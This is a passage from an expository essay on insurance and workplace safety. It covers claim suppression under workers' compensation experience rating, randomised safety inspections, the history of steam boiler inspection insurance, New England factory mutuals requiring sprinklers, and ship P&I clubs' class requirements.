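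The most damaging possibility is claim suppression, in which an employer discourages or contests claims so that its record improves without the workplace becoming safer. *Claims suppression & other harms*, on the Ontario campaign site Injured Workers Online, describes employers who keep paying injured workers their wages, or tell them to take sick leave, so that no claim reaches the board. Others promise the whole workforce a bonus if nobody reports an accident, which turns colleagues against anyone who does. The site also cites newspaper investigations that found employers reporting injuries as involving no lost time even when the worker had gone to hospital.

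According to the site, employers have also dismissed injured workers on pretexts and hired temporary staff for dangerous jobs so that the injuries would not count against them. In the site's view, experience rating punishes an honest employer that has one unlucky accident, rewards a dangerous one that hides its injuries, and gives firms a reason not to hire anyone with a disability or a history of injury.

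British Columbia's compensation board commissioned a study of how common claim suppression is. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury* (2021), about half of workers whose injury or illness kept them off work did not report it to the board. Between 4% and 13% of injured workers had been pressured or offered inducements by an employer not to claim. The Tyee (2022), a local news site, puts the number of unreported injuries in 2019 at about 45,000.

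Most of these workers had other reasons for not claiming. Among those who lost at least two days of work and did not file, 40% did not know they were entitled to benefits or how to apply, and almost 36% thought it wasn't worth their time. About 14% felt pressure not to claim, including from colleagues. Just as many workers would be unaware of the scheme under flat premiums, so the 45,000 figure does not measure the harm done by experience rating.

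Experience rating reduced claims in British Columbia by about 8%, and employers there now discourage between 4% and 13% of injured workers from claiming. If most of that pressure began with experience rating, it could account for the whole fall, but nobody measured it before 1986, so how much of it was new is unknown. Petrie, who reviewed the system for the board in 2018, links claim suppression to experience rating in a report covered by The Tyee (2025), which says that only four cases of dissuading workers from reporting resulted in penalties.

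Employers can also fight the claims that workers do make. Campolieti and colleagues cite a study by Hyatt and Kralj, who found that experience-rated employers in Ontario were more likely than other employers to appeal against claims. According to Kniesner and Leeth, self-insured firms demand more second opinions from doctors and more often dispute that an injury happened at work. Some of these challenges are useful, because workers sometimes claim for injuries that happened at home. But whether or not the challenges are justified, a resulting fall in claims does not mean that the workplace has become safer.

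Employees of self-insured firms also return to work about 10% sooner on average. An early return can help a worker recover and keep a job. But Injured Workers Online (2015) warns that workers who return too soon can turn a temporary injury into a permanent one, or injure another part of the body while protecting the injured part. Colleagues who take over the heavy lifting may be hurt too. This might help explain the rise in long-term disability in British Columbia, though claims records alone cannot show it.

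Neuhauser and colleagues devised a test for hidden claims. Employers have most to gain from hiding cheap injuries, and can hide them more easily, so claim suppression should raise the average cost of the remaining claims. In California the average cost did not change, and the researchers concluded that the fall in claims was a real improvement in safety. By the same test, employers in British Columbia may have hidden claims. The average medical-only claim there cost $83 over the whole period, and the average rose by $41 after experience rating began.

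The test can miss claim suppression when employers do several things at once. Hiding the cheapest claims raises the average cost, but bringing seriously injured people back to work early lowers it, so the two effects may cancel out. The larger fall in lost-time claims in California is similarly ambiguous, since a worker on light duties may need only medical benefits.

A French study avoids some of these difficulties by looking at working conditions, which an employer cannot improve by contesting a claim. Lengagne (2016), in *Experience Rating and Work-Related Health and Safety*, compared changes in premium rates with indicators of bad working conditions across sectors of industry and construction in 2005. The results are consistent with firms improving conditions when they face higher premiums. However, Lengagne used one year of data on whole sectors and assumed that firms respond differently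 to increases and decreases in premiums. The findings support the idea that experience rating improves safety but do not give a reliable estimate of how much.

### Deaths are harder to hide

Employers can persuade workers not to report minor injuries, such as a sprained wrist, but can hardly conceal deaths. If experience rating only encouraged employers to suppress claims, deaths would not fall. The results from Ontario's forestry and construction industries, and the studies that link higher benefits to fewer deaths, are therefore the best evidence against the injured workers' case. They suggest that at least some employers respond by making work less dangerous.

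The results from British Columbia do not contradict this. Deaths there were so rare that Campolieti and colleagues could not have detected even a large effect. They estimated a fall of about 13%, with a standard error of about 50 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a fall of 20%, no change, or a substantial rise.

Evidence about deaths does not settle whether the fall in minor claims is real, because deaths and minor injuries have different causes. Kniesner and Leeth (2000), in *Workplace Safety Policy*, report that transport accidents cause over 40% of workplace deaths in the United States, and assaults and suicides cause about another 17%. A haulage company that makes its drivers rest may save lives without preventing many back injuries. The same company could also hide those back injuries, so deaths can fall while minor claims drop only because injuries go unreported.

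### Diseases that appear after the premium is paid

Experience rating gives employers almost no reward for preventing diseases that take decades to develop. A worker who breathes in asbestos or silica dust may not fall ill until after leaving the job, and may have worked for several employers by then. Doctors often cannot say which job caused the illness, or whether work caused it at all. Kniesner and Leeth note that Social Security Disability Insurance covers most industrial disease in the United States. What an employer pays towards that programme does not depend on its own record of illness among workers.

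Even a reliable claim would arrive too late to influence the firm much. Suppose a firm's dust causes a disease that costs $1 million thirty years later, and the firm has to pay all of it. If the firm can earn 10% a year on its money, that bill is equivalent to about $57,000 today, so it would not pay $100,000 now for a ventilation system certain to prevent the disease.

The diseases left out account for a large share of deaths caused by work. The American workplace safety agency's report *Adding Inequality to Injury* (2015) cites estimates that past exposure to hazardous substances at work causes about 50,000 deaths a year in the United States, while accidents on the job killed 6,218 American workers in 1997.

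Kniesner and Leeth describe a thermometer factory in Brooklyn where employees recycled mercury in a windowless cellar. In 1985 one of them broke an elbow at work, and the doctors who treated it discovered mercury poisoning. City officials then tested 64 employees and found hazardous levels of mercury in about a third. Workers' compensation registers an injury like a broken elbow at once, but the poisoning had gone unnoticed for years. Government inspectors had done little better. They had fined the company $1,400 in 1981 for mercury fumes but did not know about the cellar until a former employee told them.

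### Government inspections as a yardstick

Inspections by a public agency offer a useful comparison because researchers have studied them using random selection. Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, said inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. There was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years.

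The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous. Total injury costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries, so the average cost of an injury fell by about 18%. If firms had been hiding their cheapest claims, that would have raised the average. The result applies to single-site firms with at least ten employees in hazardous Californian industries, and it excludes any effect on firms that feared an inspection but did not have one.

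A larger trial by the same researchers found a smaller effect. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the trial, a federal programme used a lottery to select workplaces with high injury rates for inspection. Among 13,251 workplaces, being selected reduced injuries that kept people off work by an average of 3% over four years. In workplaces that inspectors visited, these injuries fell by 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The results narrowly missed statistical significance. They may understate the effect, because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the comparison group.

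A single inspection seems to reduce injuries by 3% to 9%, similar to the extra 3% to 8% fall at Californian firms whose factor rose above 1. The evidence for inspections is better because firms were selected for them at random. But experience rating affects every eligible firm every year, while Kniesner and Leeth calculate that a typical American worker would see a federal inspector once in 75 years. They regard inspections as largely ineffective and would rather strengthen experience rating, though they wrote before the randomised trials.

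The comparison suggests that insurers might save money by sending their own inspectors. Workers' compensation cost the firms in the Californian study an average of $25,253 a year, so a saving of 26% would be worth about $6,600 a year. A federal inspection in the later trial cost about $3,400. An insurer that achieved the same saving at a similar cost would recover its money within a year.

Insurers cannot fine anyone, and fines may be part of why public inspections work. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries, but only limited to mixed evidence that inspections themselves do. It also found moderate evidence that injuries fall with a greater degree of experience rating, which ties an employer's premiums to its claims record.

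### How large the safety effect is

For ordinary accidents such as falls, cuts and strains, experience rating probably prevents between 2% and 10% of injuries. The significant results from California, an extra fall of 3% to 8%, lie within this range, although they measure the response to a higher factor rather than the effect of the whole system. British Columbia's 8% is better treated as an upper estimate for its mild scheme, because some of the missing claims were probably unreported injuries. Experience rating may prevent more than 10% of injuries at newly rated small firms and at construction firms that could lose contracts.

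Fatal accidents probably fall too, but no study gives a reliable estimate of the effect of experience rating alone. The evidence on permanent disabilities conflicts, as they rose in British Columbia but fell in Ontario, where they were already falling. There is little reason to expect any effect on diseases that appear long after exposure. The studies also do not separately estimate the effect on explosions and other rare accidents with many victims, which the premium formula gives firms little reason to prevent.

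## Steam boiler insurance and its inspectors

Boiler insurers have sent out inspectors since 1859 to find weaknesses before they cause accidents, whereas experience rating is based on accidents that have already happened. For long periods, these insurers spent several times as much on inspection as on claims.

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel that bursts when the pressure inside is more than the metal can bear. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch, but from the early nineteenth century engineers used pressures above 30. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes how poorly many owners understood the danger. Attendants put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

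### From inspection to insurance

After a disastrous explosion in 1854, the engineer William Fairbairn urged Manchester's manufacturers to hire inspectors jointly. The body they formed in January 1855, later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association, began with 271 members. A firm paid £2 to join and £1.50 a year for each boiler. The association's inspectors examined the boilers and reported to the owners, but they could only advise. Fairbairn hoped the scheme would also remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

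If a boiler exploded after an inspection, the association lost nothing. Some owners refused to join for that reason, and in 1859 the Steam Boiler Assurance Company began to sell inspection and insurance together. The association replied with the moral hazard argument, that insurance would "induce a carelessness which the committee think should be punished rather than rewarded". But it lost business to the insurers, and in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, which Bartrip calls insurance in all but name.

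Insurance could make the inspectors careless too. Many owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, because it was a cheap way to get them inspected. With so little money at stake, the insurer sometimes decided that an inspection was not worth the trouble.

American boiler insurance began in Hartford, Connecticut, where a boiler explosion at a railway-car factory killed 16 workers in 1854, according to *Fales & Gray Explosion Underscores Need for a Hartford Hospital*. Three years later, a group of young local businessmen formed the Polytechnic Club to discuss science. They concluded that boilers burst because the pressure exceeded their strength, and that better materials, better design and regular inspection would prevent explosions, which many people then regarded as acts of God. The club led to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866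 as the first boiler insurer in the United States. The company says its founders saw insurance as a reason to inspect boilers and a guarantee that the inspection was good.

### What the contract required

Like fire and ship insurers, Hartford made safety a condition of cover. It examined each boiler and refused to insure it until the owner had put it in good repair. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed Hartford's report for February 1869, when the company had about 2,500 boilers in its care. That month its inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with a hammer and knocked a hole through it. The inspectors found 22 safety valves carrying too much weight and condemned four boilers as beyond repair.

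After the first examination, the inspector returned at intervals. Internal examinations were the most useful, but the owner had to stop the boiler for them. Many owners were reluctant to lose production, and one British insurer told Parliament that in such cases it had to cancel the policy or inspect only the outside. A report that Hartford Steam Boiler (1907) sent to the owner of two boilers shows what a full visit covered. Inside, the inspector had found no mineral scale, corrosion or pitting. The bracing was tight, and the seams showed no sign of distress.

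The insurer also set the pressure at which the owner could run the boiler, and at first it charged more for higher pressures. According to Fitch's 1916 paper, *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, Hartford's early yearly premium was 1% of the sum insured at 80 pounds per square inch and rose with pressure to a maximum of 1.5%. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid between $40 and $60 a year. Pressure stopped being an important part of the price in the early 1880s.

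An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could not order the owner to shut it down. The chairman of a British insurer told Parliament in 1870 that his company could only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of owners who had kept using boilers the company rejected, sometimes with disastrous results.

Later American policies let the insurer act faster. Smith's *Boiler and Machinery Insurance* describes the standard contract of the early 1940s, under which any representative of the insurer who found a dangerous condition could suspend cover immediately by written notice. The owner did not pay for the period of suspension. Strictly, the notice suspended only the insurance, though Smith thought it let the insurer stop the boiler.

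When a boiler failed, the standard policy paid first for damage to the owner's property. Anything left of the policy limit went towards damage to other people's property. Cover for injuries to people other than the firm's own workers cost extra. The policy excluded fire damage, even if the explosion had started the fire. It also excluded lost production, which the owner could insure separately.

### Where the premium went

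Fitch put the cost of inspection at about half of all premium income. According to Smith's more exact figures, American insurers owned by shareholders spent 41.3% of boiler premiums on inspection from 1937 to 1941, 12.3% on claims, and 30.3% on commissions and other selling costs. These companies spent more on inspection for boiler and machinery insurance than for workers' compensation insurance, which brought in more than twelve times as much in premiums.

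The split varied with the kind of boiler. In a fire-tube boiler, hot gases pass through tubes surrounded by water, while in a water-tube boiler, which is often much larger, the water is inside the tubes. The table gives Smith's figures for all American insurers, with claims from 1936 to 1940 and inspection costs from 1939 and 1940.

| Type of boiler | Claims per 1,000 boilers a year | Inspection, share of premium | Claims, share of premium |
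|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, low pressure | 1.3 | 60.4% | 2.2% |
| Fire-tube, high pressure | 2.8 | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Water-tube, high pressure | 10.5 | 37.8% | 12.2% |

So much inspection may not have paid for itself. Out of every $100 in boiler premiums, the shareholder-owned companies spent about $41 on inspection and $12 on claims. Inspection saved them money only if claims would otherwise have exceeded $53, more than four times their actual level. That is possible, but the insurers had reason to inspect either way, because owners valued the inspections as well as the coverage. An explosion could stop a factory for weeks, and the basic policy did not cover the stoppage.

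Boiler insurers set premiums by the type and size of the boiler, the number of sites and the amount of cover. They did not use experience rating. A high-pressure fire-tube boiler produced about one claim every 360 years, so an owner's record was almost no guide to the risk. A careful owner paid as much as a careless one with the same equipment. The inspector's visit and the threat of losing cover, rather than the premium, pushed owners to take care.

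### Whether insurance made boilers safer

The national counts combine insured and uninsured boilers, so they don't allow the obvious test, which is to compare explosion rates for the two groups among boilers of the same type. These yearly averages come from Bartrip's British figures, which omit many early explosions.

| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 10 | 21 |
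| 1850s | 25 | 49 |
| 1860s | 48 | 71 |
| 1880–1885 | 38 | 39 |

The number of boilers grew rapidly after 1870, so the risk from each one must have fallen by much more than these totals did. Insurers and associations were responsible for only part of the decline. In 1870 they inspected fewer than 20,000 of Britain's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. If those boilers were otherwise typical, perfect inspection could have reduced the national total by at most about a fifth.

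The firms that paid for boiler inspection were probably not typical. A witness told Parliament that they were the ones that looked after their boilers anyway. An insurer that turns away bad boilers will also have a good safety record, even if nobody repairs them.

Boilers were getting stronger at the same time. Makers began to replace wrought iron with mild steel from 1865, and took up drilling and machine riveting in the 1870s. An act of 1880 made it easier for injured workers to sue their employers. Bartrip lists private inspection as one of several possible causes of the decline, and does not try to estimate how much each contributed.

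The rate of explosions on American steamboats fell sharply before the country had any boiler insurer. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. Its figures imply that the average rate fell by about 80% between 1825–29 and 1847–51. To explain the fall, the paper points to many small improvements in equipment, such as a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked. Boats also came to have fewer owners, each with more reason to supervise the crew.

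Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in 1838, which had no clear effect, and a stronger one in 1852. The average rate for 1853–57 was 73% below that for 1847–51. Langlois and colleagues accept that the second law had a dramatic initial effect, though new pumps and better water gauges had come into wide use only shortly before it. Fitch also noticed fewer explosions of railway locomotive boilers, most of which were uninsured, soon after a federal commission began to regulate their design and inspection.

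The case for the insurers rests on what their inspectors found. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) sorted 219 British explosions over four years by cause. In 62, or 28%, only a periodic examination could have revealed the fault. Another 95 came from bad construction or repair, and 54 from faults that a careful attendant should have prevented. Marten believed that regular examination would have caught nearly all of these. He was chief engineer of a boiler insurer and had a service to sell, so 28% is the safer estimate of the share that examination could have caught, though the true share is probably higher.

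The insurers also inspected more thoroughly than the American authorities. State and city laws required only a hydraulic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure above its normal working level. According to Marten, dangerously corroded old boilers had passed this test at twice their working pressure. Hartford's inspectors went inside the boilers and often found dangerously corroded ones in places where the law already required a yearly inspection.

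Fitch reproduces a count from Hartford's magazine of 1,685,920 defects found between 1906 and 1915, of which 184,240 were dangerous. If just one in a hundred of the dangerous defects would have led to an explosion, inspectors prevented about 184 explosions a year. That is more than the 170 that Hartford recorded nationwide in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. One in a hundred is a guess, and owners would have found some of the defects themselves, but correcting so many dangerous faults probably prevented some explosions.

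Inspection therefore very probably made insured boilers safer, perhaps much safer. Its contribution to the general decline is unknown, but in Britain around 1870 it can only have been modest.

British insurers may also have delayed protection for everyone else. In July 1869, directors of one boiler insurer went to London to lobby against a bill for compulsory inspection, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it the next month without a debate. Bartrip thinks private inspection almost certainly delayed government action. At least four-fifths of the country's boilers had no independent inspector at the time, so the delay could have led to more deaths than the insurers' inspections prevented.

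### The Brockton explosion

On the morning of 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed, fire spread through the ruins, and 58 people died. The boiler was insured, and inspectors had examined it regularly since its manufacture in 1891. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in Hartford's own magazine, *The Locomotive*, reports that the company's inspector checked the inside on 28 December 1904 and found no defects. As far as the records show, the factory did not use the boiler again until the day before it exploded.

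The maker had joined the boiler's plates by overlapping their edges and riveting them together. In such a lap joint, a crack can start on the hidden surface where the two plates touch and grow until the plate has almost no strength left. An inspector cannot see the crack from either side unless it breaks through. Hartford had an obvious interest in this explanation, but two state inspectors gave the inquest the same account of lap joints as the insurance experts. Canavan (2018), in *The Grover Disaster*, blames overwork instead, because the boiler was designed for a three-floor factory and the company had added a fourth floor. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and said the moral blame lay with whoever had devised this type of boiler.

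The remedy for hidden cracks was a different kind of joint, since even a diligent inspector could not have solved the problem by visiting more often. American Machinist described an earlier explosion of a well-kept boiler that killed a Hartford inspector within five minutes of his entering the boiler room. Hartford's own magazine called lap-joint cracks well-known sources of danger, yet the Grover boiler had stayed insured for 13 years.

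One likely reason is that an insurer that refused every lap-joint boiler would have lost customers to its rivals. Another is that it had little to lose from even a terrible explosion. Fitch says that insurers had long considered about $5,000 a suitable average cover for one boiler. At that figure, the factory's two boilers would have been insured for $10,000, or 4% of the estimated $250,000 in property damage. The actual policy may have been larger, but with limits of this size, insurers had much less reason than the victims to demand a safer design.

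### From company rules to public codes

Massachusetts responded to the disaster with the strictest boiler laws in the country, and Canavan says that its code later became the national model. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915. Hartford Steam Boiler says its "Hartford Standards" had an earlier influence, quickly becoming the specifications for how to design, build and maintain boilers. This is plausible, because inspectors sometimes examined a boiler in the maker's workshop before it was used, as they did with the Grover boiler, and a maker whose boilers failed inspection would have had trouble selling them. However, those standards did not keep the lap joint out of the Grover factory.

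Private inspectors could also carry out inspections required by law. In 1866 a British engineer, Robert Rawlinson, proposed that a private body should inspect every boiler and that government factory inspectors should be able to see its certificates. The Home Office liked the idea but did nothing. Many American states later adopted a similar system, requiring regular inspections and accepting those done by licensed insurance inspectors. This makes an insurer's advice much harder to ignore, since an owner whose boiler fails inspection may lose the right to run it as well as the insurance.

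Explosions continued under the new laws. In December 1910 a boiler exploded at an ice company near Pittsfield, Massachusetts, killing 17 people. It had reportedly passed an inspection that summer, and early accounts blamed a faulty safety valve, according to US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company*.

### Why boilers were easy to insure

Thousands of factories used boilers of a few common types, so insurers could learn from one boiler what to expect of another. Smith's figures for 1936 to 1940 cover about 2.7 million years of operation by boilers and related equipment, with roughly 12,000 claims, which is enough data for actuaries to price each type separately. Hartford's founders had no such data in 1866. According to Fitch, they looked at the meagre experience of the English companies and relied largely on their own judgment. Moderate errors about the average boiler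 mattered less because they inspected each one before insuring it and could reject the worst.

Most boilers decayed slowly and visibly, although lap-joint cracks were an exception. Marten describes a pair in Wales that exploded together in 1864 after about eight years of corrosion, which people had watched and thought harmless. Other boilers became dangerous in less than two years, but that still left time for an inspector making periodic visits to find the damage.

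Boiler explosions were common enough for engineers to work out their causes, so inspectors could learn where to look. Marten collected records of 1,046 explosions, mostly from the nineteenth century, and could assign a cause to 649. Nearly all of these were caused by corrosion and wear, excess pressure, faulty construction, collapsed internal tubes, or a lack of water against the hot plates.

Finally, no single explosion was likely to ruin an insurer. The policy limit capped each payment, and an explosion in one town did not cause explosions in others. Several boilers in the same plant could explode together, though, as 36 did at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894. By 1916 some policies covered several hundred thousand dollars, and insurers were reinsuring part of the risk with other companies.

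Fitch thought it impossible to calculate the risk of the worst explosions, even with fifty years of American experience, and compared the attempt to predicting earthquakes from past ones. The paper's pricing formula includes ten cents per $1,000 of cover, multiplied by the number of boilers, partly to allow for catastrophes. Beyond that, Fitch advised providing the best possible inspections.

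## Safety rules as a condition of cover in factory and ship insurance

Boiler insurers would not cover a dangerous boiler until its owner repaired it. The fire insurers of New England's textile mills went further and told owners what equipment to install. The clubs that insure shipowners rely on outside inspectors and can refuse to pay when an owner ignores the inspectors' instructions.

### Conditions and discounts

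An insurer that wants factories to install sprinklers can offer a discount to those that do, or it can make sprinklers a condition of cover. A factory that forgoes the discount pays more but is still insured, while one that doesn't meet the condition may be refused a policy or get no payment after a fire. Marine insurers often call the owner's promise to meet such a condition a warranty.

Discounts work better than conditions when a precaution costs some firms much more than others. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out in their Cato Institute article that each policyholder can compare the discount with its own costs, so only firms that can take the precaution cheaply will do so. A condition makes every firm pay for the precaution, even those for which it is a waste of money.

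An insurer needs less information to make a precaution a condition of cover than to set the right discount for it. The right discount depends on how much the precaution reduces losses, which early fire insurers seldom knew. The Boston Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company sorted its mills into ten classes in 1879, but only three classes had enough mills to give a reliable average. In the others, one large fire could distort the figures for years. Atkinson (1900), in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, warned against setting rates from statistics alone. An insurer with such poor data could still judge that sprinklers made a mill safer, and require them.

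Conditions can also be cheap to enforce. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that an insurer can accept what applicants tell it and investigate only the few who later make a claim. But a fire may destroy the evidence, and the mill insurers carried out inspections before any fire.

### The New England factory mutuals

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a woollen mill in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had made the mill safer, but the insurer refused. According to Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, premiums were rising that year for all mill owners, whatever their record. FM's *Our history* describes how Allen then recruited other owners interested in preventing fires. Together they founded a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders.

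Each member of a factory mutual paid a deposit at the start of the policy. The company used the deposits to cover losses and expenses, and returned the rest as a dividend. If fires used up the deposits, members owed an extra payment, called a retrospective premium, of up to five times their deposit. None of the associated factory mutuals had to ask for one between 1850 and 1900.

A small mutual could not afford to cover the full value of a large mill. According to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, Allen's company insured no mill for more than $15,000, so he formed another company in 1848. Owners spread their insurance over several companies. By 1900 the factory mutuals covered about $1 billion of property, which Atkinson put at 4% of the fire risks insured in the United States.

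The mutuals admitted only mills with good fire protection. At first they would not insure the picker rooms, where machines opened the raw cotton or wool, because the danger of fire was too great. The owners probably bore that risk themselves. Picker rooms soon had much better protection than the rest of the mill, and Atkinson later calculated that they had also lost less to fire in proportion to their value.

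Atkinson became president of the Boston company in 1878. Until then, officers of the mutuals had visited each mill about once a year, usually a few weeks before its policy ran out. He introduced quarterly inspections and cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that could not meet his standards. The company found enough new mills to replace them, and the total it insured rose from $43 million to $44.5 million in a year.

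### Why the mutuals made sprinklers compulsory

An automatic sprinkler is a valve held shut by solder. The heat of a fire melts the solder, releasing water onto the flames before they spread far. Few mills had sprinklers in 1880, and some of Atkinson's fellow insurers doubted that they would work. Atkinson feared that fires in ever larger mills with faster machines would ruin the mutuals, and told his colleagues that sprinklers "must be made a condition, cost what it might". Fitting the mills with sprinklers took twenty years, with more than half of the work done in the first ten.

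Atkinson's figures suggest why a discount might have failed. Sprinklers cost about 1% of the value of the property they protected, or $1,000 for a mill worth $100,000. From the company's past fires, he estimated that full protection would have cut its average losses from 16.5 cents a year per $100 insured to about 10 cents. If the company had passed the whole saving on to the owner of a $100,000 mill, the discount would have been $65 a year, and the sprinklers would have taken about 15 years to pay for themselves.

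An owner who lost membership of the mutual stood to lose much more than $65. In 1850 the mutuals charged about three-quarters of what older, shareholder-owned insurers charged for the same property, and the Boston company's average premium was about $1 per $100. At those prices, the owner of a $100,000 mill would have paid a shareholder-owned insurer about $330 a year more, and would have lost the dividend as well. Sprinklers that cost $1,000 and kept the mill in the mutual would therefore have paid for themselves in about three years.

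The $65 probably understates what sprinklers were worth, because many mills already had them in the later years covered by Atkinson's average. It also leaves out the business an owner lost while a burnt mill stood idle, which Atkinson thought might matter more than the damage itself. Owners who considered all this had good reason to buy sprinklers even if the insurer didn't require them. Atkinson said he wanted them to do so because they understood the danger, not because the insurer insisted.

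### Safer mills or a better choice of mills

Between 1850 and 1900 the Boston company's losses averaged 16.5 cents per $100 insured. Its average premium, before dividends, fell from about $1 per $100 in its first policies to 85 cents in 1878. Because premiums were so much higher than losses, members got much of their money back as dividends.

As with boilers, some of the low loss rate came from turning away bad risks. Atkinson looked for good managers and rejected mills lit by gasoline vapour. He would not insure buildings in crowded city districts, where a member had no control over a dangerous neighbour. The mutuals also charged lower prices because they paid no commissions to agents, a saving unrelated to fire prevention.

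However, the choice of mills does not easily explain why some losses fell. When Atkinson listed the causes of past fires, he first noticed how many had started with a broken lantern. He found no safe lantern in use in the mills. The company worked with a manufacturer for five years to develop one, and afterwards it had no large loss that it could blame on a faulty lantern, though electric light later replaced many of the lamps. Paper mills had cost the mutuals far more than other mills until the mutuals raised their rates and persuaded owners to change the design of the buildings. Over the next ten years, no fire in a paper mill cost the Boston company more than $5,000.

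About 130 of the company's 1,927 fires caused more than four-fifths of its losses, so it could reduce losses most by stopping small fires from becoming large ones. Atkinson believed that automatic sprinklers where the fire began would have prevented the heavy damage in each of the four worst fires. In one case, the owner had already agreed to install more sprinklers as a condition of renewal, and the work was six weeks from completion.

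By 1883 the mutuals were insuring cotton, woollen and paper mills at much lower premiums than the average for well-built churches, schools and hospitals. A mill full of cotton dust is not inherently safer than a church, so even very careful selection of mills can hardly explain the whole difference. Selection probably explains most of the mutuals' early price advantage, but much less of their later advantage. Atkinson's estimate implies that full sprinkler protection cuts losses by about 40%. But he was judging his own policy and gives no separate loss rates for mills with and without sprinklers.

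### Testing laboratories and fire codes

A rule requiring mills to have fire hoses achieves little if the hoses burst. Atkinson complained that makers of unsafe hoses advised customers to hang up a cheap one to satisfy the insurance inspectors. The mutuals responded by testing equipment and publishing lists of reliable makers. In 1886 they hired an engineer, John R. Freeman, who persuaded manufacturers to build fire pumps to a common standard.

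The mutuals also investigated how fires started. After a fire jumped from loom to loom across a weaving room, Atkinson had the lubricating oil tested and found that 24% of it evaporated in ten hours at 140 degrees. He told the makers of such oils that he would warn every member against using their products. They threatened to sue, but a year later he could not find any of the dangerous oil on sale. Several members told him that the study had saved them more on lubricants in two years than they had spent on insurance.

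Other fire insurers built a laboratory of their own. The companies asked to insure the 1893 Chicago World's Fair were worried about its miles of electrical wiring, so they hired an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect it. According to *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025), insurers then paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In 1895 Merrill's team carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, which had grown to $300,000 by 1916. Manufacturers paid UL to inspect their products because buyers trusted its label, and by 1923 UL was issuing 50 million labels a month.

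Fire risk was harder to reduce in cities, because no single shopkeeper could improve the water supply or rebuild the street. In 1904 a fire in Baltimore destroyed more than 1,500 buildings. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, a trade association of insurers, published a model building code the next year and spent $183,635 inspecting 55 large cities. Crawford and Goh report that 43 of the cities spent a total of $5 million on fire defences within 18 months of the first report.

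Insurers began to offer lower premiums to a whole town if it passed a building code or demolished its most dangerous blocks. Cities that did so were partly trying to bring down their insurance rates, according to *Conflagration in Baltimore* (Rhodes, 2015). Great city fires ended, but Rhodes also credits better firefighting and the spread of electricity, so the insurers' share of the improvement is unknown.

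The factory mutuals' successor, FM, is one of the world's largest insurers of commercial property, according to Fortune's *Factory Mutual Insurance Company*. FM's engineers still inspect clients' sites. The company publishes its engineering standards as data sheets on subjects that include sprinklers, storage, pressure vessels and human error (FM, 2024). At a research campus in Rhode Island, it sets fire to full-size racks of stored goods to see what will put the fires out. FM Approvals, its certification arm, says this work led to new kinds of sprinkler for warehouses.

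### How a ship's insurance depends on its class

A classification society is an organisation, usually a private company, that sets standards for building and maintaining ships. Its surveyors examine a ship at intervals, and a ship that meets the standards is "in class". Many governments also let these societies carry out legally required safety inspections.

Most shipowners insure their liabilities, such as claims for damaged cargo, injured crew or pollution, with mutual insurers called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Under the *Conditions of cover* of Gard, a large club, a ship must stay in class with a classification society that Gard approves, and the owner must carry out the repairs that the society requires by its deadline. The owner must also tell the society about anything that might have damaged the ship. For example, if a ship runs aground on soft mud and seems unharmed, the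 owner must still report it because the hull may have weakened.

An owner who breaks these rules loses the right to payment for any claim that arises during the breach, even one unrelated to it. If a safety certificate has lapsed, for example, Gard can refuse to pay for a sailor's broken leg. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because Gard does not have to prove what caused the accident. But if the certificates are valid and the crew makes a mistake that breaks the safety regulations, Gard cannot use the rule to refuse the claim. Otherwise the policy would exclude much of the ordinary carelessness that owners buy insurance to cover.

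West P&I's *Onboard Repairs* (2017) describes an owner who repaired part of a ship's structure without telling the classification society. The repair was poor and led to a large claim for damaged cargo. It was then unclear whether the club would pay any of it.

P&I clubs can overlook a breach. Under Britannia P&I's *P&I (CLASS 3)*, members "warrant" that their ships will stay in class, but the club's board may waive the requirement. Gard, another club, says it needs strong reasons to grant a waiver. Waivers keep some owners from losing cover over a technicality, but members would soon ignore the rule if a club always forgave breaches.

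### When the owner pays the inspector

Shipowners choose and pay the societies that inspect their ships, so a surveyor who insists on an expensive repair may lose the customer. Gard says that owners often change societies because they disagree about how much repair a ship needs and want a less demanding inspector. The Swedish Club, another mutual, observes that the strictest societies may not attract the most ships.

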